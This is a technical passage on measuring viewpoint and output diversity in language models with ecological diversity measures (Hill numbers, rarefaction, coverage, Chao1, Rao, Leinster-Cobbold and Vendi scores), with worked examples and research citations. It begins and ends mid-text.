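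Converting an index to an effective number never changes which of two sets scores higher on that index. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared the grammar of news text using raw entropy and the raw probability of a difference, and found that recent instruction-tuned models used less varied constructions than older base models. Conversion would not change that ranking, but it would make the size of the gap easier to interpret.

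Because of the doubling property, if a researcher separates positions by the reasons given for them, and each position divides evenly between two reasons, the model's score doubles at every order without any change in its answers. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring the quality of medical data, similarly warns that when a numerical scale is cut into categories, the result depends on how wide the categories are and ignores their order. On a five-point scale of support for a car ban, "against" and "strongly against" would count as no closer than "against" and "strongly for".

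### Diversity profiles

A diversity profile is a graph of the Hill number against *q*. P's profile is a horizontal line at 4. Q's starts at 8, falls steeply and crosses P's at about *q* = 0.58. Q is more diverse below that order and P is more diverse above it, so if a paper reports only one order, the choice of order determines which ranks as more diverse.

Profiles don't always cross, and when they don't, the ranking is the same for every *q*. Liu and colleagues compare a forest of ten species with 100 trees each to a forest with 900 trees of one species and 100 of another. The first scores 10 at every order, while the second scores 2 at order 0 and about 1.2 at order 2.

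Newman and Peres-Neto use a crossing to pose a dilemma in which a biologist can protect only one of two sites, one with more species and the other with a more even mix. They argue that more data would not settle the choice, since each value of *q* reflects a priority and none is scientifically correct. Hurlbert made much the same point about weights in 1971. Hill's family replaced a collection of unrelated indices with one adjustable setting, which makes the choice of weights visible but does not supply the objective weights that Hurlbert thought were missing.

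The choice of order can reverse a conclusion about whether a language model's output has become more or less diverse. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text that it had written itself. After nine rounds, richness had fallen: the first 13,000 words of the model's output contained 24 percent fewer different words than the original model's. But the collision entropy had risen by 0.91 bits. Collision entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the order-2 Hill number, so the effective number of words at that order had risen by about 88 percent.

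Both are correct, because the model had lost many rare words and also used the most common ones less often. In the full texts, which were longer, "the" fell from 4.9 to 1.8 percent of all words. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words from the count, diversity fell at orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity.

Whether diversity rose or fell at each order depended on the temperature used to generate the training text. At 0.9 it fell at all four of these orders, and at 1.1 it rose at all four. As the temperature increased between those values, order infinity changed from a loss to a gain first, at about 0.93, followed by order 2 at 0.96, order 1 at 1.00 and order 0 at 1.04. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the retrained model used more different words than the original, so a short sample would have hidden the loss of richness.

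Srivastava counted words rather than views, so the experiment does not show whether training a model on its own output removes positions or spreads the answers more evenly over them. Either could happen. If further training turned Q into P, half of the positions would disappear while the order-2 number rose from 1.6 to 4. A researcher who measured only the order-2 number would report that the model had become more pluralistic.

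The direction of change also does not show whether the text got better or worse. After the nine rounds at a temperature of 1, the model was much worse at predicting a human-written novel. Training on human text also reduced the number of different words and made the most common one less dominant, but in that case the model's predictions improved. Srivastava recommends reporting the profile for a stated amount of text together with a separate measure of quality, and notes that *Evaluating the Diversity of AI-Generated Content with Diversity Profiles* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) independently recommends profiles across orders and scales. *Metric Hub* likewise advises comparing several values of *q*.

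Orders 0, 1 and 2, along with the shares, are probably enough for most reports on viewpoints. A list of eight percentages takes up less space than a graph, and readers can use it to calculate any other order.

### Evenness indices

Since richness and the effective number disagree about Q, it is tempting to measure evenness on its own. The best-known index is Pielou's *J*, the entropy divided by the highest entropy possible with the same number of positions *S*:

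$$J = \frac{H}{\ln S}$$

Evenness is 1 if all positions are equally common and approaches 0 if nearly all answers express the same position. P has an evenness of 1, and Q has an evenness of 0.92 / 2.08 = 0.44.

But *J* also depends on richness. *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* compares communities whose order-1 effective number is half their number of species. *J* is 0.50 with 4 species, 0.75 with 16 and 0.89 with 512. A researcher who relied on *J* would conclude that the largest community was the most even, although the fraction is the same in all three.

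That fraction, $^{1}D/S$, is an alternative index, and for Q it is 0.31. But the effective number can't be less than 1, so the fraction can't be less than 1/*S*, which falls from 0.25 for four positions to 0.002 for 512. Jost (2010), in *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity*, argues that no formula can remove this dependence on richness, because diversity can't mathematically be split into independent richness and evenness parts. Richness, however, can be split into diversity and unevenness. Q's eight positions are its effective number of 2.5 multiplied by an unevenness factor of 3.2.

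Real data show a weaker version of the same problem. *Does Evenness Even Exist?* finds a rank correlation of 0.18 between *J* and the number of species in a large set of ecological samples. The paper attributes this to samples missing rare species, which makes the remaining species look more even. The same would happen with a small sample of answers from Q. The paper also argues that Hill numbers cannot replace an evenness index, because a measure that doubles when richness doubles cannot isolate evenness.

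Some indices have worse faults. One of them, proposed by Alatalo, is:

$$E = \frac{{}^{2}D-1}{{}^{1}D-1}$$

*Evenness indices once again* tests the index on two sets of shares across three categories. The first set is 80, 10 and 10 percent, and the second is 80, 19 and 1 percent. The second is plainly less even, but the index gives it 0.67 and the first 0.58. The paper also concludes that most of the published indices it examines lack at least one of the properties it requires.

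An evenness index may add little to a profile. *Quantifying evenness and linking it to diversity, beta diversity, and similarity* derives five classes of evenness index, all of which depend only on richness and a higher-order Hill number. Readers can therefore calculate several of these indices from a report that gives orders 0, 1 and 2. A separate index is useful mainly for showing how far a model favours some of its positions over others, and then *S* should appear next to it.

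### Which order suits pluralism

When biologists choose the order of a diversity measure, they decide how much a rare species counts. How much a rare viewpoint should count depends on which kind of pluralism a researcher wants to measure.

Order 0 is the natural starting point for Overton pluralism. A position doesn't become less reasonable because few people hold it, and minority positions are the ones a model is most likely to leave out. Weighting positions by their frequency in the output would make a missing minority position hard to notice. If Q replaced one of its rare positions with the dominant one, its order-2 score would fall only from 1.59 to 1.48, while its richness would fall from 8 to 7.

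But richness (order 0) gives a position that appears once the same weight as one the model takes often. Suppose all of a model's hundred answers favour the ban and the sorting program mislabels one of them. Richness doubles to 2, while the order-1 score is 1.06 and the order-2 score is 1.02. Given how often judges disagree about individual texts, richness could consist largely of such errors. A researcher could count only positions above a minimum share, but choosing that threshold is another judgement. Q has eight positions with a threshold of 2 percent and only one with a threshold of 5 percent.

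The choice of order also depends on how people use the model. Most users ask a question only once, so they are unlikely to see a position that Q takes 3 percent of the time. Order 1 or 2 describes their situation better than order 0, which counts every position the model could have produced. Order 0 is more relevant to someone who generates a hundred answers to collect ideas.

With the number of positions fixed, every Hill number above order 0 is highest when all positions are equally common. *Metric Hub* lists this as a limitation, since a uniform distribution "might not always be desirable". Opinion in a population is seldom uniform. In the earlier example, 85 percent of residents favour the ban and 5 percent hold each of three other positions. A model whose answers matched these proportions would have an order-1 score of 1.8 and an order-2 score of 1.4. A model that gave each position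 a quarter of its answers would score 4 on both, but would make each minority view seem five times as common as it is.

For distributional pluralism, then, it makes more sense to compare the model's profile with the population's than to aim for a high score. A score above the population's can be as much of a fault as one below it. Even a perfect match is weak evidence, because Hill numbers depend on the shares and not on which position has which share. Suppose a model opposes the ban in 85 percent of its answers and takes each of the other three positions in 5 percent. Its profile is identical to the residents', but its total variation distance from them is 0.80, so four fifths of its answers would have to change position to match theirs.

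## Comparing samples of different sizes

The shares that go into a Hill number come from a sample, and a small sample usually misses some rare positions. Model Q from the previous section has one dominant position and seven rare ones, so a sample of twenty answers contains 4.2 positions on average, and a sample of a hundred contains 7.7. A researcher who collected twenty answers in March and a hundred in June could conclude that Q now expressed many more positions, even though it had not changed.

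Dividing the number of positions by the number of answers overcorrects for sample size. Q would score 0.21 with twenty answers and 0.08 with a hundred, for the same reason that distinct-n falls as a text grows. Gotelli and Chao (2013), in *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Species Diversity, and Biotic Similarity*, warn that this kind of rescaling grossly overestimates the richness of small samples. Ecologists have better methods, which also work for answers sorted into positions.

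### Rarefaction

Rarefaction reduces the larger sample to the size of the smaller one. Suppose a sample of *n* answers contains $S_{\text{obs}}$ positions, and $X_i$ of the answers take position *i*. A random subset of *m* answers then contains, on average, this many positions:

$$S(m) = S_{\text{obs}} - \sum_i \binom{n-X_i}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}$$

Each fraction is the probability that the subset misses position *i* entirely.

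For example, suppose a model gives 50 opinions that fall into 18 positions. Four positions have eight opinions each, four have two and ten have only one. A random half of the sample would contain about 12 positions: about five of the ten seen once, three of the four seen twice and nearly always all four of the common ones. If a second model gave 25 opinions covering 12 positions, the first model would have more positions in the raw counts, 18 to 12, but the two would be about equal when compared at 25 opinions each.

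*Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) applies this to spiders from two kinds of forest plot. Plots where researchers had logged the hemlock trees yielded 252 spiders of 37 species. Plots where they had killed the trees but left them standing yielded 168 spiders of 26 species. Reducing the first sample to 168 spiders lowers its richness to 31.7, so almost half of the gap of 11 species was due to the difference in sample size. The same reduction lowers the order-1 Hill number by 4 percent and the order-2 number by 1 percent, because these depend less on rare species. Unequal sample sizes therefore distort richness, the natural measure for Overton pluralism, more than they distort the other two measures.

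Rarefaction can't make up for a very small sample, because all samples look alike when reduced to a few answers. Gotelli and Chao suggest at least 20 to 50 individuals per sample, and preferably many more.

### Sample completeness

Sample completeness is the share of a model's output that belongs to positions already seen in the sample. Ecologists call it coverage. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate it, which grew out of their codebreaking work in the Second World War. If $f_1$ is the number of positions seen exactly once, then:

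$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

In the example, completeness is 1 − 10/50 = 0.80, because ten of the 50 opinions take a position that doesn't appear among the other 49. Any of those ten would have been new if it had arrived last, so the chance that the next opinion is new should be about 20 percent.

Chao and colleagues give a more accurate version, which also uses $f_2$, the number of positions seen exactly twice:

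$$\hat{C} = 1 - (1-a)\,\frac{f_1}{n}, \qquad a = \frac{2f_2}{2f_2 + (n-1)f_1}$$

With $f_2$ = 4, the result is 0.803, so the correction hardly matters here. They also cite a result that the average squared error of the simple estimate is about 1/*n*, which means a typical error of roughly 14 percentage points for 50 opinions and 3 points for 1,000.

A completeness of 0.80 means that the positions in the sample account for 80 percent of the model's output, not that the sample contains 80 percent of the positions. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* describes a hypothetical community in which three species make up 50, 30 and 15 percent of the individuals and a hundred others make up 0.05 percent each. A sample that contains only the three common species has a true completeness of 95 percent, yet it misses 100 of the 103 species. Completeness is also easier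 to estimate than richness, because very rare positions add almost nothing to a model's total output, however many of them there are.

### Chao1

The number of unseen positions matters to anyone who wants to know a model's full range. The usual estimate is called Chao1, and it relies on the same two counts:

$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If no position appears exactly twice, $f_1(f_1-1)/2$ replaces the fraction. Common positions are certain to turn up, so they carry almost no information about the positions the sample missed. When many positions appear once and few appear twice, the sample has probably missed many of the rare ones.

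The 50 opinions give 18 + 10²/(2 × 4) = 30.5 positions. Gotelli and Chao describe this as a lower bound, because a model could have any number of positions too rare to appear in the sample. The bound is itself an estimate and can be too high. Their variance formula gives it a standard error of 10.7, almost as large as the 12.5 unseen positions it adds. A report could safely state that the model probably has more than 18 positions, but not that it has 30.

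### Equal size or equal completeness

*Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) argues for comparing samples that are equally complete rather than equally large. A sample of a given size may capture nearly all the species in a community with few species but only a fraction of those in a community with many, so comparing samples of equal size makes the two communities look more alike than they are.

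If one model has 4 equally common positions and another has 40, samples of 20 answers from each contain 4.0 and 15.9 positions on average. This suggests a ratio of four to one, but the true ratio is ten to one. To reach a completeness of 0.68, the first model needs 4 answers and the second about 45. Those samples contain 2.7 and 27 positions on average, which gives the correct ratio. Comparing samples of equal completeness therefore preserves the doubling property of Hill numbers, unlike comparing samples of equal size.

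Chao and Jost's real example uses beetles from two sites in Osa, Costa Rica, one in old forest and one in regrown forest.

| Comparison | Species in old forest | Species in regrown forest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beetles caught (237 and 976) | 112 | 140 | 0.80 |
| Equal size (237 each) | 112 | 70 | 1.60 |
| Equal completeness of 0.65 (237 and 56) | 112 | 31 | 3.58 |

The raw counts rank the sites in the wrong order. Comparing samples of equal size corrects the ranking, but it understates the old forest's lead because one sample is 65 percent complete and the other is 85 percent complete.

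The figure of 3.58 is not the true ratio either, because the ratio changes with completeness. It is 1.81 at a completeness of 0.40 and 2.56 at 0.55. The doubling property guarantees the same ratio at every level of completeness only if the two sources have the same pattern of common and rare species, so a paper that reports such a ratio needs to report the completeness too.

*On species richness and rarefaction* treats the two methods as measures of different characteristics, which seems right for language models. Comparing ten answers from each model is fair if we want to know what people see when they ask a question ten times. Equally complete samples are better for comparing the models' whole ranges of viewpoints.

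Researchers can collect more answers from a language model much more easily than ecologists can collect more beetles. Chao and Jost recommend sampling until completeness reaches a chosen level, so that the samples can be compared directly without discarding data. Extrapolating from a sample that is too small is riskier. Chao and colleagues consider it reliable for richness only up to about double the sample size, though it remains reliable further out for orders 1 and 2.

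### Independent draws and correct labels

All these estimates assume that each observation is an independent random draw. Separate conversations with the same prompt and settings nearly meet this assumption, but asking a model for an answer unlike its earlier ones violates it. If the model complies twenty times, every position appears once, so completeness comes out as 0 and Chao1 estimates 210 positions, even if the model can produce no more.

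Several opinions from one answer are not independent either. If an essay states a rare opinion three times, counting each statement makes the opinion look more common than it is. Ecologists face the same problem when animals of one species cluster together, so they often record only whether a species is present in each trap or plot. Similarly, an evaluator can record only whether an opinion appears in each answer. The number of opinions found in only one answer then replaces $f_1$, and the formulas need small adjustments.

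The estimates also assume correct labels, and they are unusually sensitive to over-splitting, where a program gives an opinion its own position although it belongs with others. The table shows the effect of wrongly separating some of the 50 opinions from the four common positions.

| Opinions wrongly separated | Positions seen | Seen once | Completeness | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 10 | 0.80 | 30.5 |
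| 2 | 20 | 12 | 0.76 | 38.0 |
| 5 | 23 | 15 | 0.70 | 51.1 |

If a program wrongly treats five opinions as separate positions, it adds five to the raw count but more than twenty to Chao1, because the formula squares the number of positions seen only once. If it makes this error with 2 percent of opinions, estimated completeness cannot exceed 0.98, no matter how many answers the researcher collects. The opposite error, merging different positions, hides rare ones and makes the sample look more complete than it is.

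Microbiologists also face this problem, because errors in reading DNA can look like rare species. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* replaces the observed number of species seen once with an estimate before calculating diversity. For opinions, it is probably simpler to have people check every position that appears only once, because there are seldom many such positions.

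### Factual claims by 27 language models

*What and Whose Knowledge?*, by Dustin Wright and colleagues, measures how many different claims about the world a language model makes, and compares models at equal completeness. They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and August 2025. The 155 topics included general ones, such as nuclear weapons and free speech, and people and events from 12 countries, such as the Berlin Wall. For each topic, they filled in 200 templates based on requests that people had written, such as "write me an essay about" the topic.

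Each model answered every prompt twice, once from its training alone and once with retrieval, which added passages from the top 20 search results to the prompt. This produced 1.7 million responses. For comparison, Wright and colleagues collected up to 40 web pages per topic from a Google search.

Llama 3.1 70B then split the texts, three sentences at a time, into 70 million single claims. To group them, the researchers compared each claim with the six most similar earlier ones, using the two-way entailment test from semantic entropy. They used a separate clustering program to break up groups of more than 100 claims. For each topic, they reduced the models' samples to the completeness of the least complete one and calculated the order-1 Hill number, here an effective number of claims.

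Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average of the models, with 2,621 effective claims per topic, more than five times as many as GPT-4o. Web search scored 3,110, or 18.7 percent more than GPT-5. The real gap is probably larger, because the search samples were often less complete than the model samples. Few people read forty pages on a topic, so the comparison concerns what is available to many readers together.

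Retrieval added an average of 656 effective claims to a base of about 940. It helped more on topics from some countries, including the United States and India, than on others, and the gain was larger where the search results were more diverse (a correlation of 0.73). Larger models were less diverse. Models with up to 8 billion parameters made 219 more effective claims than medium-sized models, and those with 27 billion or more made 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and therefore return to the same material. Another possibility is that small models make more mistakes, since varied errors raise the score, which does not depend on whether a claim is true.

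Claims wrongly left ungrouped also raise the diversity score and lower estimated completeness. A model judge classified 13.8 percent of the ungrouped claims it checked as belonging in an existing group. If these errors are equally common for all models, the rankings may not change, but a model that words the same claim in more ways could get a higher diversity score than it should. The completeness formula also treats each claim as an independent draw, although the average response contributed about 40 claims.

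A model could make thousands of different factual claims about nuclear weapons, from their history to their cost, and still oppose the weapons in every essay, so the results on size, retrieval and time don't show which models express more positions. The same procedure can be applied to positions by extracting opinions, grouping them, equalising the samples' completeness and then calculating a Hill number. But each group would have to be a position, and two-way entailment does not identify positions. There would also be far fewer groups, so a few hundred answers might be a nearly complete sample, and a larger share of the rare positions would come from mislabelled opinions.

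### Epistemic coverage and its threshold

A sample can be complete even when the model's range is very narrow. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked ten models for texts about well-known people in six professions. Given the prompt "Write a short article about a well-known physicist" 100 times, Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking every time. No name appeared exactly once, so estimated sample completeness is 1. Yet Llama 4 gave only one of the 1,077 names on Wikipedia's list of physicists, or about 0.1 percent.

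Kirsten and colleagues call this second quantity epistemic coverage. If *A* is the set of valid answers to a question and *A*′ the set of answers a system gives, epistemic coverage is the portion of *A* that appears in *A*′. They call it narrow if:

$$|A \cap A'| < \tau$$

The threshold τ is the minimum acceptable coverage. As written, it applies to the number of valid answers given, not to their share of *A*. Kirsten and colleagues do not set a general value because the right one depends on how many valid answers exist, how open the question is and what the user needs. For example, a high threshold is easier to justify for a class of students, who might otherwise all receive essays on Einstein, than for someone who wants one example.

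The share also depends on the reference list. All ten models together named 70 of the listed physicists and 77 of the listed women philosophers, which is 6 percent of the first list but 24 percent of the second, because the second has only 316 names. For the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, Wikipedia lists 12 proofs and the wider literature has at least 200. A model that produced three of the Wikipedia proofs would cover 25 percent of that list but at most 1.5 percent of the proofs in the literature. For contested questions, the list would have to contain views that people hold, and such a list is harder to compile.

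Kirsten and colleagues also told each model which names it had already used and asked for another, 100 times per prompt. Gemini 3 produced an average of 88 valid names, while 100 ordinary requests yielded only about 3 percent as many. Sample completeness and Chao1 could not have predicted the extra names from the ordinary answers, because both describe a model's answers to one particular prompt, and a different prompt can bring out answers that the first almost never would.

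## Diversity measures that weigh how similar positions are

Hill numbers reflect richness and evenness but ignore disparity, because they treat any two positions as wholly different. Suppose a set contains four equally common versions of a car ban that differ only in timing. It scores 4 at every order, the same as the four positions in Set B.

Ecologists had the same problem when measuring the diversity of species. Leinster and Cobbold write in *Measuring diversity* (2012) that non-specialists are amazed to learn that the usual indices score six dramatically different species no higher than six species of barnacle. The ecologist E. C. Pielou made the same objection in 1975. Ignoring similarity also makes a diversity score depend heavily on where taxonomists draw the boundaries between species. For microbes those boundaries are often unclear, but biologists can still measure how similar two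 DNA samples are. The boundaries between opinions are often just as unclear.

### Rao's quadratic entropy

In 1982 the statistician C. R. Rao proposed measuring diversity as the average difference between two individuals drawn at random. If $p_i$ is the share of position *i* and $d_{ij}$ is the difference between positions *i* and *j*, from 0 (identical) to 1 (wholly different), the formula is:

$$Q = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

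Take a model that favours a full ban, a ban with an exemption for delivery vans, and no ban, each in a third of its answers. Suppose the two bans have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to "no ban". The similarity matrix, with the positions in that order, is:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The difference between two positions is 1 minus their similarity, so the three pairs differ by 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Each pair can come up in two orders, each with a probability of 1/9, which gives *Q* = 2 × (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 9 = 0.42. If the positions were completely different, *Q* would be the probability that two answers disagree, 0.67.

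Rao's measure does not change if a sorting program splits a position into identical parts, because the difference between the parts is 0. But the measure is not an effective number, so ratios between its values are misleading in the way Jost described for other raw indices.

### The Leinster-Cobbold family

Leinster and Cobbold combined Rao's idea with Hill's adjustable order *q*:

$${}^{q}D^{Z} = \left(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{1/(1-q)}, \qquad (Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

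The quantity $(Zp)_i$ is the average similarity between position *i* and a randomly drawn answer, which Leinster and Cobbold call the position's ordinariness. In the example, it is (1 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.67 for each ban and (0.1 + 0.1 + 1) / 3 = 0.40 for "no ban". The diversity is 1 divided by the average ordinariness over all answers.

The order determines the type of average. Order 2 uses the ordinary mean, 0.578, so the diversity is 1.73. Order 1 uses the geometric mean, 0.562, which gives 1.78. Both results are a little below 2, which seems reasonable for two nearly identical positions and one very different from them.

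If all similarities between different positions are 0, the formula reduces to the Hill numbers. At order 2 it equals 1/(1 − *Q*), which converts Rao's measure into an effective number. The doubling property still holds for sets of answers that are completely different from each other.

The main practical benefit is that small differences in sorting affect the score less. Leinster and Cobbold give the example of a community of three species, with shares of 10, 30 and 60 percent, in which taxonomists divide the largest species into two equal ones. If the two new species are treated as completely different, the diversity of order infinity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. If they are given a similarity of 0.9, it rises only to 1.75. A program that splits positions too finely therefore inflates this score less than it inflates a plain count, as long as the similarity matrix records that the fragments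 are nearly the same.

The diversity measure of order 2 can be computed without sorting answers by position, because it depends only on the average similarity between two randomly drawn answers. The difficulty is then deciding how similar each pair is, instead of which answers share a position.

A low score can come from few positions, uneven shares or high similarity, and the score alone does not show which. *Decomposing diversity into measures of evenness, similarity, and richness* splits the index into those three components. A simpler option is to report the Hill number of the same order alongside the index. In the example, the drop from 3 to 1.73 comes entirely from similarity.

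### The Vendi score

Many papers on language models use a different measure, which Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, designed for collections of individual items with no categories. For *n* answers, it starts from a matrix *K* of their similarities to one another and divides every entry by *n*. The next step is to find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_n$ of the result and take the exponential of their entropy:

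$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Each answer can be represented as an arrow of length 1, with the similarity of two answers given by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The eigenvalues, which add up to 1, describe how the arrows are spread over perpendicular directions. If all the arrows point the same way, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the score is 1. If all the arrows are perpendicular to one another, every eigenvalue is 1/*n* and the score is *n*.

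In the example, one answer for each position is enough, and the eigenvalues are 0.641, 0.326 and 0.033. The smallest reflects the slight difference between the two bans. The entropy is 0.764 nats, so the Vendi score is 2.15.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) extended the Vendi score to other orders in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* by using the eigenvalues of *K*/*n* in place of the shares in Hill's formula. They prove that if any two items are either identical or completely different, the nonzero eigenvalues are exactly the shares of the distinct items, so the Vendi scores equal the Hill numbers. A version for positions with unequal shares replaces each entry of *K*/*n* with $\sqrt{p_i p_j}\,K_{ij}$. For very large samples, where computing the eigenvalues is slow, the software library *seqme* (2025) offers an approximation.

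| Order | Hill number | Leinster-Cobbold | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.83 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.78 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.93 |
| Infinity | 3 | 1.50 | 1.56 |

At order 0, the Vendi score counts the nonzero eigenvalues, so two positions that differ even slightly count as fully distinct. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring the diversity of image generators, because low orders are more sensitive to rare items. This advice is risky for viewpoints. At order 0.1, the example scores 2.84, almost the plain count, so most of the effect of weighing similarity is lost.

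### Why the two scores differ

At order 2, the Leinster-Cobbold score is 1 divided by the average similarity, while the Vendi score is 1 divided by the average squared similarity. Squaring turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.1 into 0.01, so partial similarity lowers the Vendi score less. This is why the Vendi score is 1.93 and the Leinster-Cobbold score is 1.73. At order 1, the Vendi score rises to 2.15 because the small eigenvalue has more influence.

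The gap between the two scores is widest for moderate similarities. At order 1, two equally common positions with a similarity of 0.5 have a Leinster-Cobbold score of 1.33 and a Vendi score of 1.75. Both scores are "effective numbers of positions", but they treat partial similarity differently, so a paper that reports one has to name it.

Friedman and Dieng regard the difference as an advantage of the Vendi score, because their score responds to correlations between features. Suppose four answers each support a ban or a tax and cite pollution or safety as the reason. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they share both policy and reason, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. In the first set, two answers favour a ban because of pollution and two favour a tax because of safety. In the second, the answers cover all four combinations. The average similarity is 0.5 in both sets,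 so both have a Leinster-Cobbold score of 2, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first set and 2.83 for the second.

That increase makes sense for a count of arguments. For a count of positions, 2 is the better answer, since both sets contain only a ban and a tax. (If the similarities depended only on the policy, both scores would be 2 for both sets.)

A test on computer-generated molecules gives better support for Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score. One model ranked among the most diverse by the average difference between its molecules, although its output included clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. The Vendi score ranked the same model as the least diverse. An average could similarly overstate the diversity of a language model that repeats a few very different answers word for word.

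The Vendi score can rise when two positions become more alike, a weakness the other two measures lack. Suppose a moderate position has a similarity of 0.7 to each of two extremes, and the extremes have a similarity of 0 to each other. With equal shares, the Vendi score is 1.93. If the similarity between the extremes increases to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the Vendi score rises to 2.06, while the Leinster-Cobbold score of order 2 falls from 1.55 to 1.45.

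*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives a similar counterexample, and *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) gives another with three points. These counterexamples show that greater differences between species can sometimes lower the score, contrary to a theorem in *A Unified and Predictive Measure of Functional Diversity* (Dieng and Pasarkar, 2025). That paper also tested 15 indices on four simulated ecosystems. Only the Vendi score, Rao's measure and one other index behaved as expected in all four, so this test gives no reason to prefer the Vendi score to Rao's much simpler formula.

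The Vendi score also requires a similarity matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and similarities judged one pair at a time may not meet this condition. Suppose a judge rates a full ban and a ban with one exemption as 0.9 similar, and the bans with one and two exemptions as 0.9 similar, but rates the full ban and the ban with two exemptions as 0 similar. One eigenvalue is then −0.09, which has no real logarithm, so the score is undefined.

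| Property | Rao | Leinster-Cobbold | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same when a position splits into identical parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equals the number of positions if they are equally common and wholly different | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doubles when two equally large and diverse, wholly different sets are combined | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never rises when two positions become more alike | Yes | Yes | No |
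| Works with any similarities from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

### The dispute over choosing similarities

Critics of these measures object that no objective rule determines how similar two species are, and the same is true of two opinions. The chosen similarity values can change which community ranks as more diverse. In one example, Leinster and Cobbold compare butterflies from the canopy and understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. For six species of one subfamily, the Hill number of order 2 is 3.7 in the canopy and 3.2 in the understorey. When Leinster and Cobbold give species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, a value they admit is arbitrary, the scores become 2.4 and 2.8. The ranking reverses because 72 percent of the canopy butterflies belong to a single genus, compared with 41 percent in the understorey.

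They reply that diversity *is* subjective, because it depends on which characteristics matter. For example, several strains of a malaria parasite look almost identical when researchers compare their whole genomes, but much more diverse when they compare only the genes that affect how the immune system recognises the parasite. Similarly, two essays about cars may have similar text but express opposite opinions, so a measure of viewpoint diversity has to compare their positions.

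Leinster and Cobbold also argue that nobody can avoid choosing a similarity matrix. Even a plain count uses one, in which every pair of different species has a similarity of 0. They consider this an extreme assumption that contradicts what biologists know.

This reply is correct, but a plain count is easier to check, because people can judge whether two answers take the same position more easily than whether the similarity of two positions is 0.9 or 0.7. In the three-position example, lowering the similarity of the two bans from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the Leinster-Cobbold score of order 2 from 1.73 to 1.88, and lowering it to 0.5 raises the score to 2.05. A careful report would therefore give the score for a range of plausible similarities.

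A diversity score can depend heavily on how similarity is measured. Friedman and Dieng calculated the Vendi score of five human captions for the same image, with similarity based on shared word sequences. The average was 4.88 out of 5, which mostly reflects differences in wording, since all five captions described the same picture.

Vendi scores can also bunch together near 1. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculated them for all 501,942 possible groups of five from 38 language models. The 200th highest score was only 1.01 to 1.02, depending on the test, when similarity was based on meaning, and 1.62 to 2.10 when it was based on how the models appeared to generate their output. The low values partly reflect how the paper scaled distances, and it uses the scores only to rank groups, not to compare levels across the two kinds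 of similarity.

Rankings may be more robust than scores. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) calculated the Vendi score with five different embedding models, and the same method of generating ideas came first every time. This check covered one language model and one benchmark, and all five similarity measures were based on embeddings. Replacing embeddings with judgements about positions would be a harder test. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) warns that a Vendi score calculated from embeddings counts geometrically distinct embeddings rather than distinct pieces of evidence.

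When two diversity scores are computed from the same similarities, their agreement is not independent evidence that either is right. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports both the Vendi score and the average embedding distance, and notes that they should agree because they share a similarity matrix. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same embedding model. The samples being compared should also be the same size, because *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) proves that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score rises with sample size.

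### When dropping the moderate view raises the score

Rao's measure can be higher when a model leaves out a moderate position. Suppose three positions on cars lie on a line, with no restrictions at 0, a ban on weekdays only at 0.5 and a full ban at 1, and the difference between two positions is the distance between them. If a model gives half of its answers to each extreme, two random answers are at opposite ends half of the time, so the measure is 0.50. If it spreads its answers evenly over all three positions, the measure is 2 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 9 = 0.44.

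More generally, if the moderate position has a share *m* and the extremes split the rest equally, *Q* is (1 − *m*²)/2. Any moderate answers lower the score, but a 10 percent share lowers it only from 0.5 to 0.495.

With similarity defined as 1 minus distance, the two extremes score higher than the even spread at every order of the Leinster-Cobbold family. The extremes always score 2, while the even spread scores 1.83 at order 0, 1.82 at order 1 and 1.80 at order 2. Order 0 of the Hill numbers suits Overton pluralism, but once the formula includes similarity, even order 0 gives a higher score for leaving out a reasonable position.

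Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, explain when this happens. They prove that for any symmetric similarity matrix, some mix of shares gives the highest possible score at every order at once. To find it, one can first look for weights *w* that give every position the same total similarity to the whole weighted set:

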